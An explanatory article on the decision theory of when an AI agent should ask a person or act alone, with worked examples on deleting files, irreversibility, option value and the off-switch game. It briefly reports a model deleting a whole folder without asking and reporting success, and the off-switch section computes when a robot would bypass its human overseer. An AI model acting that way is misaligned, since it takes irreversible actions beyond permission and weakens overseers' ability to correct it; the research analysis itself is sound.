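# How optimal ask rates change with stakes, human reliability and agent competence

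## How can the choice between asking and acting be written as a calculation?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, taking actions such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. At most steps, it can act on its own judgment or stop and ask a person. Asking lets the person catch mistakes, but an agent that asks about everything saves nobody any work. Using decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the agent can decide each case by estimating the average loss from acting and from asking, then choosing the option with the smaller loss. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, and researchers have since applied it to e-mail software, robots and language-model agents.

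### An agent about to delete files

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to clear out old test data. The agent finds a folder that fits the description but could also hold the only copy of a colleague's results. Should it delete the folder or ask the developer first? Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, gives deleting files as an example of something Claude might need permission to do.

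The choice between asking and acting depends on four quantities. Agent competence, p, is the probability that the agent's own choice in this case is right. Human reliability, h, is the probability that the outcome is right if the agent asks and the person really considers the case. The stakes, L, are the loss from a wrong action compared with a right one. The burden of asking, c, covers the person's time and attention plus the delay, and must be in the same units as L.

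If the agent acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the outcome is still wrong with probability 1 − h, and the question costs c whatever the answer, so the expected loss is (1 − h)L + c. Asking is the better choice when (1 − h)L + c is smaller than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

(h − p)L > c

The left-hand side, (h − p)L, is the improvement in the chance of being right multiplied by the stakes. Subtracting the cost of asking, c, gives the value of asking, (h − p)L − c, and the agent should ask whenever this value is positive.

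Suppose h = 0.95, L = 100 and c = 2, with L and c measured in minutes. Looking at the folder takes 2 minutes, and rebuilding the data after a mistaken deletion takes 100. An agent with p = 0.85 expects to lose 15 minutes by acting and 5 + 2 = 7 by asking, so it should ask. With p = 0.97, it expects to lose 3 minutes by acting and still 7 by asking, so it should act. It should also act at p = 0.94, even though the person is slightly more reliable, because asking would save an expected 1 minute of rebuilding but take 2 minutes.

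The switch comes where the two losses are equal. Solving for p gives the required confidence, the probability of being right below which the agent should ask:

p* = h − c/L

In the example this is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93.

### The threshold, seen from both ends

The same switching point can be expressed as a probability of error. The asking threshold is the smallest probability of error at which asking pays, 1 − p*, or

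(1 − h) + c/L

which is 0.07 in the example. The agent's chance of error has to exceed the person's own chance of error by enough to cover the price of the question, measured as a fraction of the stakes. When the stakes rise, c/L shrinks, so the asking threshold falls and the required confidence rises. Both descriptions fit an agent that asks more readily.

The literature does not use "threshold" consistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied when language models hand a decision to a human, and they use "threshold" to mean a required confidence. It equals 1 − c/L because the correct answer in their set-up is by definition whatever the human prefers, which makes h equal to 1. The paper itself also uses the word in two ways. The introduction links a preference for escalating to a lower threshold, but in the results the models that escalate most have the highest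 thresholds. Only the usage in the results fits their formula.

Setting h = 1 in the running example raises the required confidence from 0.93 to 0.98, so an agent that treats a good reviewer as infallible will ask about many cases it should have handled alone.

### Why the ask rate is a different number

The ask rate is the share of decisions on which the agent asks. It depends on the threshold and on how p varies from case to case, since some folders are obviously junk and others are not. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0.80 and 1. The agent should ask whenever p is below 0.93, which covers 0.13 of a range 0.20 wide, so the ask rate is 65%.

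The average loss per decision would be 10 if the agent always acted, 7 if it always asked, and about 5.8 if it followed the rule. Most of the rule's improvement over always acting comes from cases near p = 0.80, where asking reduces the expected loss by a net 13. Near p = 0.93, acting and asking have almost the same expected loss.

If the same agent gets easier work, with p spread evenly between 0.90 and 1, its ask rate drops to 30%, although the required confidence is still 0.93. Someone who only counts questions therefore can't tell a cautious agent from one with hard cases. To separate the two, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told each model how accurate a simple statistical predictor was on cases of that kind. They then looked for the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time, which is an estimate of the threshold.

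### Asking for a fact and asking for permission

So far, "ask" has covered both approval requests, in which the agent proposes an action and the person accepts or rejects it, and information questions, in which the agent asks for a fact or preference it lacks. Anthropic's developer documentation already separates them, listing two cases in which a program built on Claude has to go to the user: Claude tries to use a tool that the permission settings don't approve automatically, or it calls a tool made for asking the user questions. The permission settings apply whether or not the model is unsure, so for approval requests, whoever chose the settings has often already weighed asking against acting for a whole class of actions.

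*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives two examples of information questions. One coding agent is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another is building a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Neither agent has proposed anything for the person to check. The person will usually know the answer, so h is high. The instructions don't give the answer, so p may be low even for an excellent agent.

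Researchers disagree somewhat about how low p must be. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that no model, however capable, can resolve this kind of ambiguity without outside input. For example, a request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget and the tolerance for layovers. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent can sometimes find the missing detail in old e-mails, a calendar or a project's tests. That seems right, so an agent can sometimes raise p before asking anyone, though searching takes time and may turn up nothing.

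Dong and colleagues also give the general form of the calculation for information questions. The agent first finds the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs about what the user wants. Then, for each possible answer to a candidate question, it works out how its beliefs would change and which action would then be best. The value of information is the average utility of those best actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the expected utility of acting now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking, asks the question with the highest net value, and stops when no question has a positive net value.

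The basic rule is a special case. Acting now is worth −(1 − p)L, acting after the answer is worth −(1 − h)L, and the difference is (h − p)L. The longer version also includes a check on whether the answer could change what the agent does. If the agent would delete the folder whether the data came from March or April, asking about the month has no value, however unsure the agent is about it.

### Howard's clairvoyant and Horvitz's e-mail assistant

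Dong and colleagues credit the concept of the value of information to the decision theorists Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed it in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Communication engineers measured information by probabilities alone, and Howard objected that this ignored consequences. He proposed imagining a clairvoyant who could reveal the true value of an uncertain quantity, and calculating how much the decision maker's expected profit would rise. That increase is the most the decision maker should pay for any real source of information about the quantity.

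His example is a company bidding for a contract. It is unsure of its own costs, which could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and of the lowest rival bid, which could fall anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4 and the expected profit is 27/96. Learning its exact costs before bidding would add only 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth far more because it lets the company decide whether to win the contract at all.

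Learning both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. An agent that evaluates questions one at a time, as Dong and colleagues' method does, can therefore stop asking too early. For example, if the two facts cost 27.4/96 and 1.4/96, neither is worth buying alone, but the pair is.

In the folder example, a clairvoyant has h = 1, so asking one is worth (1 − p)L. At p = 0.85 this is 15, the most any question about the folder could be worth. Asking the actual reviewer, with h = 0.95, is worth 10 before the cost of asking and 8 after it. Howard noted that the theory extends to informants who are imperfect because of chance, incompetence or "mendacity".

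Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a program that read an incoming e-mail, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then either did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not, so its expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability. The best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. Typically, doing nothing is best at low probabilities, acting is best at high ones, and asking is best in between, which gives two thresholds where the basic model has one.

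The folder example shows why the second threshold is useful. Suppose the loss is 100 for wrongly deleting the folder, 5 for wrongly leaving junk in place, and 2 for asking a question, which always gets a correct answer. The agent should leave the folder alone if the probability that it is junk is below 40%, ask between 40% and 98%, and delete above 98%. It needs to be 98% sure that the folder is junk before deleting it, but only 60% sure that it isn't before leaving it. The basic model obscures this difference because it has a single L. It fits best where L is the loss from the choice the agent is about to make.

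Horvitz also let the utilities change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more of a nuisance to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability before acting. A larger screen makes the window less of a nuisance, so the required probability is lower. Users could also set the two thresholds by hand, and Horvitz remarked that doing so implies a set of utilities even if nobody has worked them out. A threshold in the basic model likewise implies how much harm a question does relative to a mistake. With h at 0.95, an agent that asks only when p is below 0.80 is acting as if a question did 15% as much harm as a mistake.

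### What the basic model takes for granted

The formula needs values for p and h, but in practice the agent has only estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that when an agent's confidence is off by a constant amount, its expected loss grows with the size of the error in either direction. In the running example, the agent should ask on 65% of decisions. If it overstates p by 0.05, it asks on 40%, and if it understates p by 0.05, it asks on 90%. Either error leads to an average loss of about 6.4 per decision, compared with 5.8 for a well-calibrated agent, whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. The difference is modest here but would grow with the stakes.

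It is also easy to use the wrong p. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) applied the calculation to a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. They stress that p must reflect the agent's own accuracy, not whether the available information is sufficient. Even if the robot's sensors provide everything needed for a correct diagnosis, the robot should ask if the model interpreting the sensor data gets the diagnosis wrong most of the time.

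Their set-up also shows that h can depend on p. The simulated human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a useless reply the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, so h is 0.80 + 0.15p, and a better robot gets better results from the same human. If the penalty is 10 higher for a wrong repair than for a right one, and 3 for a question, the robot needs a confidence of about 0.59 to act without asking, compared with 0.50 if h were fixed at 0.80. Raising the penalty for a question to 6 lowers the required confidence from 0.59 to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

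The calculation also assumes that the person really considers each case, because h is defined only for those cases. If a reviewer approves without checking, the agent still has only its own p and incurs c as well.

Wang and colleagues drop the last two assumptions, that c is fixed and that decisions come one at a time. They assign separate penalties to notifying the person, to the time spent answering, and to each period that a task stays unfinished, so a question that the agent withdraws before anyone answers it incurs only the notification penalty. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits. When several agents share one person, each question delays the others, so the penalty for asking depends on who else is waiting. But their model assumes that every answer is correct, which removes h from the problem.

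The table lists how the basic model predicts the best choice will change when one input changes and the others stay fixed, an exercise economists call comparative statics. The predicted changes in the ask rate depend on the assumption that some of the agent's cases are close enough to the threshold for its choice to switch.

| What changes | Required confidence | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes rise | Rises, but never above h | Rises |
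| Asking becomes more costly | Falls | Falls |
| The human becomes more reliable | Rises | Rises |
| The agent becomes more competent across its cases | Stays the same | Falls |
| The human's advantage, h − p, is below c/L in every case | Lies below every p | Zero |
| The human approves more requests without checking | Falls | Falls |

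## Why should an agent ask sooner as stakes and irreversibility rise?

Higher stakes raise the confidence an agent needs to act without asking, p* = h − c/L, because the time a question takes (c) becomes a smaller fraction of the loss from a mistake (L). A two-minute question takes a tenth of the time lost to a mistake that wastes 20 minutes, but only a five-hundredth of the time lost to one that wastes 1,000.

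### How far higher stakes can push the ask rate

The table applies the formula to the agent deciding whether to delete a folder, with h = 0.95, c = 2 and p spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.

| Stakes, L (minutes) | Required confidence, p* | Asking threshold | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 74% |
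| Without limit | 0.95 | 0.05 | 75% |

Raising the stakes from 20 to 100 minutes adds 40 percentage points to the ask rate, but a further tenfold increase adds only 9. The ask rate never goes above 75%, however high the stakes, because in the remaining quarter of cases the agent is at least as accurate as the person. Where the agent is more accurate, higher stakes make asking worse.

The same thing happens in a single case. At p = 0.94, a question is worth its 2 minutes only once L passes 200. At p = 0.96, asking isn't worth the time at any value of L.

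This ceiling depends on h being the same in every case. In general, the required confidence can rise only until asking the person no longer improves on the agent's own decision. For Pathak and Krishna's robot, whose human helper becomes more useful as the robot improves, that point is about 0.94. Now suppose a reviewer catches 95% of wrong deletions and never blocks a right one. Asking this reviewer always improves the odds at least a little, so the required confidence is 1 − c/(0.95L), which approaches 1 as L grows. At L = 1,000 it is 0.998, and the agent should ask about 99% of folders. Very high stakes can therefore justify asking about nearly everything only if the person rarely turns a right decision into a wrong one.

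Because the required confidence changes with L, an agent with one fixed confidence threshold will ask too much or too little at some stakes. Dong and colleagues varied the stakes in one of their tests, a guessing game in which naming the right animal earns 1 point and the right disease earns 10. If asking a question deducted 0.1 points and always revealed the answer, the agent should guess the animal once it is 90% confident, but guess the disease only at 99%.

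The smooth rise in the table also assumes that the agent's confidence can take any value. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) studies a decision gate that determines whether a robot run by a language model executes an instruction, asks about it or refuses. One version of the gate samples ten answers from the model on whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The answers were unanimous on 74% to 98% of items, depending on the model and its settings, so the resulting probabilities were bunched at a few values. The paper gives a formula for when the gate should execute after ten votes of "clear". If a needless question carries a loss of 1, all six configurations tested would execute when the loss from carrying out an unsafe instruction is 5, four would at 20, and one would at 100. When a configuration switches to asking, it does so for all of its unanimously "clear" instructions,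 so its ask rate jumps.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

So far L has combined how bad a mistake is with whether anyone can repair it. To separate the two, suppose that someone notices the mistake in time with probability m and undoes it at cost k. Otherwise it costs D. Then

L = mk + (1 − m)D

Suppose D = 1,000, k = 10, h = 0.95 and c is raised to 20. If someone notices 90% of mistakes in time to undo them (m = 0.9), L is 9 + 100 = 109 and the asking threshold is 0.05 + 20/109, or about 0.23. An agent that is always at least 80% confident has at most a 0.20 chance of error, so it should never ask. If nobody can undo a mistake, m is 0, L is 1,000 and the threshold drops to 0.07. The same agent should now ask on 65% of decisions, even though D has not changed.

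In this example, noticing mistakes matters far more than the cost of repairing them. Unnoticed mistakes account for 100 of the 109. Making repairs free would only lower L to 100, while raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower it to about 20. No question costing 20 would then be worth asking. An undo button therefore gives little protection unless someone checks the result while the button still works.

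The agent can often raise m without asking anyone. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when models ask before acting, contrasts moving a file to the trash with deleting it permanently. At p = 0.90, with the numbers above, the expected loss is 100 for deleting the folder permanently, 70 for asking first, and about 11 for moving it to the trash, if that gives m = 0.9. Where a reversible version of the action exists, it can have a lower expected loss than both options in the basic model.

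*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the instructions to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, changed from making an archive copy of one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The model deleted everything without asking and reported success.

People seem to care about reversibility too. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor (4.65 out of 5), a task the paper classed as moderate in stakes but irreversible. They wanted it to ask less strongly when the task was checking which version of an assignment to submit, even though the stakes were higher.

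The formula offers one explanation. The student could check the agent's choice of file before relying on it, so m was high, whereas nobody could recall the email. But the email was also the only action that another person would see, so the study can't separate the effect of visibility from that of irreversibility.

A common engineering rule is stricter than the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating to a human whenever confidence is below a threshold, the action would exceed a spending limit, or the action is irreversible. The last condition applies regardless of the agent's confidence or the stakes. Suppose a mistaken email would cause only 30 minutes of embarrassment and asking takes 20 minutes. With h = 0.95, the agent should ask only if its confidence is below 0.28, but the rule makes it ask every time. The rule can also increase expected loss at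 high stakes. If p = 0.99 and L = 1,000, with h and the time to ask unchanged, the expected loss is 10 from acting and 70 from asking.

There are still good reasons for such a rule. It doesn't rely on the agent's confidence, which may be much too high, and it makes more sense if the reviewer rarely blocks a correct action. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often a user should confirm an agent's steps, proposes mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions as future work. Its model counts only time, so it can't measure the value of those checkpoints.

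In a task with many steps, the stakes also depend on when the mistake happens. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so the harm it does includes everything that follows from it. Suppose a job has ten steps of 10 minutes each, and someone discovers a mistake only at the end and has to redo all the steps after it. A mistake at step 2 then wastes 80 minutes, and one at step 9 wastes 10. With h = 0.95 and c = 2, the asking threshold is 0.075 at step 2 and 0.25 at step 9. The agent should therefore ask more readily near the start, even if the steps look equally important.

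### The value of keeping a choice open

Irreversibility also matters for a reason that L leaves out. If the agent keeps the folder today, it can still delete it next week, when it may know more, but if it deletes the folder now, it can't use anything it learns later. Economists call this advantage of the reversible choice option value, or quasi-option value. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

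Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. A planner must decide whether to preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns which use is worth more. Preserving the land at first lets the planner pick the better use in every possible situation, so the expected later benefit is the average of the maximum, E[max]. A planner who ignores the chance to learn would count only the better of the two average benefits, max E. The option value is the difference:

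E[max] − max E

The value of learning the facts before choosing is never negative, because knowing them can't make the choice worse on average. This value doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used averages anyway.

The same calculation works for the folder. Suppose there is a 97% chance that it is junk, wrongly deleting it is a loss of 100, keeping junk for good is a loss of 5, and a colleague who returns in a week will settle the question. Deleting now has an expected loss of 3 and keeping the folder for good has one of 4.85, so if those were the only options, the agent should delete. But if the week's delay is a loss of 1, the agent can wait and then make the right choice for a total loss of 1. Asking someone who already knows, at a loss of 2, is better than deleting now but worse than waiting.

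The option value here is 3, the expected loss that the agent avoids by learning the truth. Waiting is better than deleting now by 2, because the week's delay reduces the payoff by 1. Fisher treats the environmental concept of option value as equivalent to the option to postpone in investment theory, but *What's the Option?* distinguishes between them. The environmental concept measures the value of learning once the planner has preserved the land (3 in this example), while the investment concept measures the net value of preserving it (2). The agent needs the net value to decide between waiting and deleting.

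Waiting helps only if something new will turn up. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the colleague has left for good and nobody else knows, waiting a week only adds 1 to the loss. The option value also has an upper limit. *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that for a choice between full development and none, it can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision, which is what Howard's clairvoyant could charge.

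Economists have disagreed about how widely the result holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, write that the 1974 papers established it for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits. Later work suggested that it often fails when the decision is how much to invest. Narain and colleagues reply that some of the conditions in that work are sufficient but not necessary, so the result can still hold when they aren't met, and that exceptions are probably rare in practice. The original result covers an agent deciding whether to delete a folder, because that choice is all-or-nothing, but deciding how many of 10,000 files to delete is closer to the disputed case.

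Small risks add up over repeated decisions. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an irreparable mistake on each decision has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake over 1,000 decisions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to avoid any such mistake and can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. It proves that, in general, the agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn, the agent's ask rate can fall towards zero while the agent stays nearly as safe as the mentor.

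*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to settings where actions permanently change what the agent can do next. The agent in the paper applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The basic model undervalues questions for such an agent because it counts only the benefit of an answer in the current case. An agent that learns this way should ask more than the formula recommends at first and less later.

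### When doing nothing is safe

In the basic model, the agent can only act or ask. Agents can often also decline to act, with a loss that doesn't grow with the size of the possible mistake. Higher stakes can then lead to fewer questions.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent about to ship something to an address it stored sixty days ago. The agent should send routine documents right away but confirm the address before sending a valuable item. The paper proves that, if the check is imperfect but easy enough to be useful, the agent should proceed when stakes are low, check when they are higher, and decline without checking when they are higher still.

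For example, suppose the address is wrong with probability 10%, a check costs $2 and gives the right answer 95% of the time, and declining to ship costs $20. The expected loss from shipping unchecked is 10% of the loss from a misdelivery. If the agent checks and ships only if the address is confirmed, its expected cost is $2 for the check, $2.80 for declining, and 0.5% of the loss from a misdelivery. The agent should therefore ship unchecked if a misdelivery would cost less than about $51, check if it would cost between $51 and $3,040, and decline above that, because a confirmed address is still wrong about 0.6% of the time. With a perfect check at the same price, the agent should keep checking however high the stakes go.

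Derner's robot gate seems to contradict this. It assigns a penalty of 4 to refusing a clear instruction and 2 to asking about an unsafe one. If the robot is unsure only whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, it should execute when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19, refuse when it is below 2/5, and ask in between. Increasing the penalty for an unsafe action from 20 to 100 raises the execution threshold to 98/99 but leaves the refusal threshold unchanged, so the robot asks in some cases where it would have executed, and refuses no more often.

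This is because asking about an unsafe instruction still costs 2, however dangerous the action is. Derner notes that a cost of 2 corresponds to a robot that carries out an unsafe instruction one time in 20 after the person confirms it. At the same rate, if an unsafe action cost 100, asking would cost 6, and the robot should refuse whenever the probability of "clear" was below 2/3. Once the loss from a failed check grows with the stakes, this model also predicts more refusals.

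### When the delay costs more than the mistake

In other cases doing nothing isn't safe. Suppose an agent notices that a database is corrupting records and has to choose a repair. While it waits for an engineer, more records are lost, and the more valuable the data, the more each minute of waiting costs. Let c = c₀ + eL, where c₀ is the fixed part of the cost and e is the fraction of the stakes lost while waiting. Asking pays when (h − p)L is greater than c₀ + eL, so the required confidence becomes

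p* = h − e − c₀/L

The required confidence still rises with L, but its ceiling is now h − e. With h = 0.95, c₀ = 2 and e = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.90, and the required confidence is 0.88 at L = 100 and 0.898 at L = 1,000. With e = 0.15, the ceiling is 0.80, so an agent whose confidence is always above 0.80 should never ask, whatever the stakes.

The ask rate can therefore fall as stakes rise if more serious cases are also more urgent. Suppose p is again spread evenly between 0.80 and 1. If L = 100 and there is no urgency, the required confidence is 0.93 and the ask rate is 65%. If L = 1,000 and a tenth of the stakes is lost during the wait, the required confidence is 0.848 and the ask rate is 24%.

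Whether the agent should ask can depend on how quickly the person replies. When the agent is 85% sure of its repair, L is 1,000 and each minute of waiting loses 1% of the stakes, asking is worthwhile only if the engineer answers within about 10 minutes.

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action available later. The term eL is a simple version of this cost that is proportional to the stakes. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) applies the approach to monitoring the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. It notes that in many emergencies further information won't arrive before someone has to act, so there is nothing to gain by waiting.

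Delay can also change which action is best. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, consider an action that helps only if a particular diagnosis is right, and helps less the later it is taken. As the benefit shrinks, the decision maker needs to be more certain of the diagnosis to justify acting. So if an agent waits for an engineer to approve a repair, the repair may no longer be worth making when the approval comes.

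LookOut, the e-mail assistant in the previous section, avoided these difficulties because its designers could assume a prompt reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) points out that LookOut's rule doesn't allow for an answer that comes late or never. When the harm from waiting builds up at a noticeable rate, the best strategy depends on that rate as well as on the agent's confidence. In practice, the agent can ask and set a deadline after which it acts alone.

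### Do people take more care when more is at stake?

All these calculations keep h fixed while L changes, but a person may look more carefully when asked about something important. Economists who study rational inattention assume that people put more effort into decisions where mistakes have worse consequences.

Suppose the reviewer can choose between a 2-minute look that is right 95% of the time and a 20-minute review that is right 99% of the time. At L = 100, the quick look is better, with an expected loss of 7 against 21, including review time. At L = 1,000, the careful review is better, with an expected loss of 30 against 52. The two are equal at L = 450. Above that point, the ceiling on the required confidence is 0.99 instead of 0.95, and at L = 1,000 the ask rate is 85% instead of 74%. If reviewers take more care as the stakes rise, the ask rate levels off at higher stakes, and at a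 higher level, than in the basic model.

It isn't clear that extra care makes people more accurate. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared how people used an AI system's advice under low and raised stakes. Those with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. This was a trend in a single experiment on advice, so it is weak evidence about people approving an agent's actions. If reviewers did behave this way, their reliability, h, would fall as L rose. At L = 1,000, a drop in reliability from 0.95 to 0.90 would lower the ask rate from 74% to 49%, even if the question still took two minutes.

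## When is the human not accurate enough to be worth asking?

Asking someone who is no more likely to be right than the agent mostly wastes their time. In the basic model, the agent should act alone whenever the accuracy gap, h − p, is smaller than c/L. The table applies this rule to the folder example as the person becomes less reliable. As before, the stakes are 100 minutes, a question takes 2 minutes, and p is spread evenly from 0.80 to 1. An agent that never asks loses an average of 10 minutes per decision.

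| Human reliability, h | Required confidence, p* | Ask rate | Average loss if the agent follows the rule | Average loss if it always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 65% | 5.8 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 40% | 8.4 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 15% | 9.8 | 17 |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0% | 10 | 20 |

Lowering h from 0.95 to 0.85 cuts the ask rate from 65% to 15%, and at 0.82 it reaches zero. The benefit of asking shrinks faster than the ask rate, because the agent asks less often and also gains less from each question. With h at 0.95, following the rule saves 4.2 minutes per decision compared with never asking. At 0.85 it saves about 0.2 minutes, so a designer might reasonably leave the questions out.

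Always asking is worse than never asking once h drops below 0.92, but asking selectively still helps until h falls to 0.82. So an experiment in which people review every case can show that human review makes results worse, even if the same people would have improved results by reviewing a few well-chosen cases.

When the human's accuracy, h, is below the agent's, p, asking increases the expected loss even if the question is free. If p = 0.90 and h = 0.85, asking raises the expected loss from 10 to 15 at L = 100, and from 100 to 150 at L = 1,000. With h at 0.82, raising the stakes to 1,000 lifts the ask rate from zero to 9%. With h at 0.80 or below, the agent is always at least as accurate as the human, so no stakes are high enough to justify asking.

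In the basic model, asking can do harm even if it takes no time, because the agent does whatever the person decides. If the agent knew how reliable the person was and could ignore the answer, asking couldn't make its choices worse on average, and it would lose only the time spent asking. It could even gain from asking someone no more accurate than itself, if that person tended to be wrong about different cases. But an agent that goes ahead after a refusal hasn't really asked for permission, so approval requests carry the full risk of a bad answer.

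### Accuracy on the cases the agent sends

The h in the formula is the person's accuracy on the cases the agent would ask about, which may be quite different from their overall accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of folders overall, but 98% of the four-fifths that the agent finds easier and 83% of the fifth it finds hardest, where p is between 0.80 and 0.84. The required confidence is 0.81 on the hard folders, so the agent should handle most of them alone, and 0.96 on the easier ones. The overall ask rate is still 65%, but nearly all the questions are now about folders the agent was fairly sure of. An agent that used the 95% average would ask about all the hardest folders, and most of those questions wouldn't be worth the reviewer's time.

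A person who is less accurate than the agent on average can still be worth asking. Someone who is right about only 85% of folders may be right about 97% of those that hold their own team's data. If those are the folders that confuse the agent, it should ask about them.

A person's accuracy, h, depends on the question, so it makes little sense to use a single reliability score for every kind. Information questions show this most clearly. A shop owner who can't program may do little better than chance when approving a database change (h is perhaps 0.5), but knows whether the shop opens on Sundays (h is close to 1).

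Confidence scores can't replace knowledge of how accurate the person is on the cases handed over. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that combine probabilities from several well-calibrated predictors on yes-or-no questions. It proves that even to guarantee doing no worse than the least accurate predictor, a rule must in effect always follow the same predictor, except when another is completely certain. So a rule like "hand over whenever confidence is below 80%" can leave the pair less accurate than either member alone, unless someone has checked how the person does on those cases.

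### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a similar calculation to study a safety problem. They wanted to know when a robot that is trying to help a person would let that person switch it off. The robot is considering some action, and the person can benefit or suffer from it. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
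- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The action is worth U to the person, who knows this value but can't simply write it down for the robot. The robot has only a belief, which is a probability distribution over U. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

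Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 20 and a 10% chance that it is worth −100. Acting has an expected value of 18 − 10 = 8. A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth 18 and Δ is 18 − 8 = 10, which is the expected harm the person would prevent. In general, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person Δ is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Their rational person corresponds to h = 1 and c = 0 in the basic model, and plays the same role as Howard's clairvoyant.

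The result depends on the person's decision being connected to U and on the robot being unsure of U. If the person allowed half of all actions at random, waiting would be worth 4, which is worse than acting. If the robot were certain the action was worth 8, it would gain nothing from waiting even for a perfect judge, and it would do worse by waiting if the person might refuse by mistake.

### A person who makes mistakes

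For a less than perfect person, the paper assumes that mistakes are rarer when more depends on the decision:

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

The person is rational when β is close to 0 and chooses at random when β is very large. In the example, a person with β = 20 allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one less than 1% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 13.1, compared with 8 for acting, so Δ is 5.1. A person with β = 100 allows the good action only 55% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth 7.2, which is less than acting, so the robot should bypass the person.

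Asking the person with β = 20 is clearly worthwhile, even though they make the right decision only about 76% of the time and the robot would be right 90% of the time by acting. Most of this person's mistakes are refusals of a good action, which lose 20, and they almost never allow the action that loses 100. Comparing h with p would wrongly suggest that asking is harmful, because that comparison is reliable only when different mistakes do similar amounts of harm.

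Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, handle this by separating the two kinds of mistake. Their robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each of those two cases. Waiting is better than acting when

(chance the action is bad) × (chance the person blocks it) × (average harm) > (chance it is good) × (chance the person blocks it) × (average benefit)

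Waiting for the person is better than acting when the harm they are expected to prevent exceeds the benefit they are expected to block. The printed theorem and corollary contain misprints, but this condition follows from the expected values in the paper's proof. With β = 20, the person prevents an expected 9.9 of harm and blocks 4.8 of benefit, so waiting is better. With β = 100, the figures are 7.3 and 8.1, so acting is better. Waiting must also be better than the robot switching itself off, which it is in both cases.

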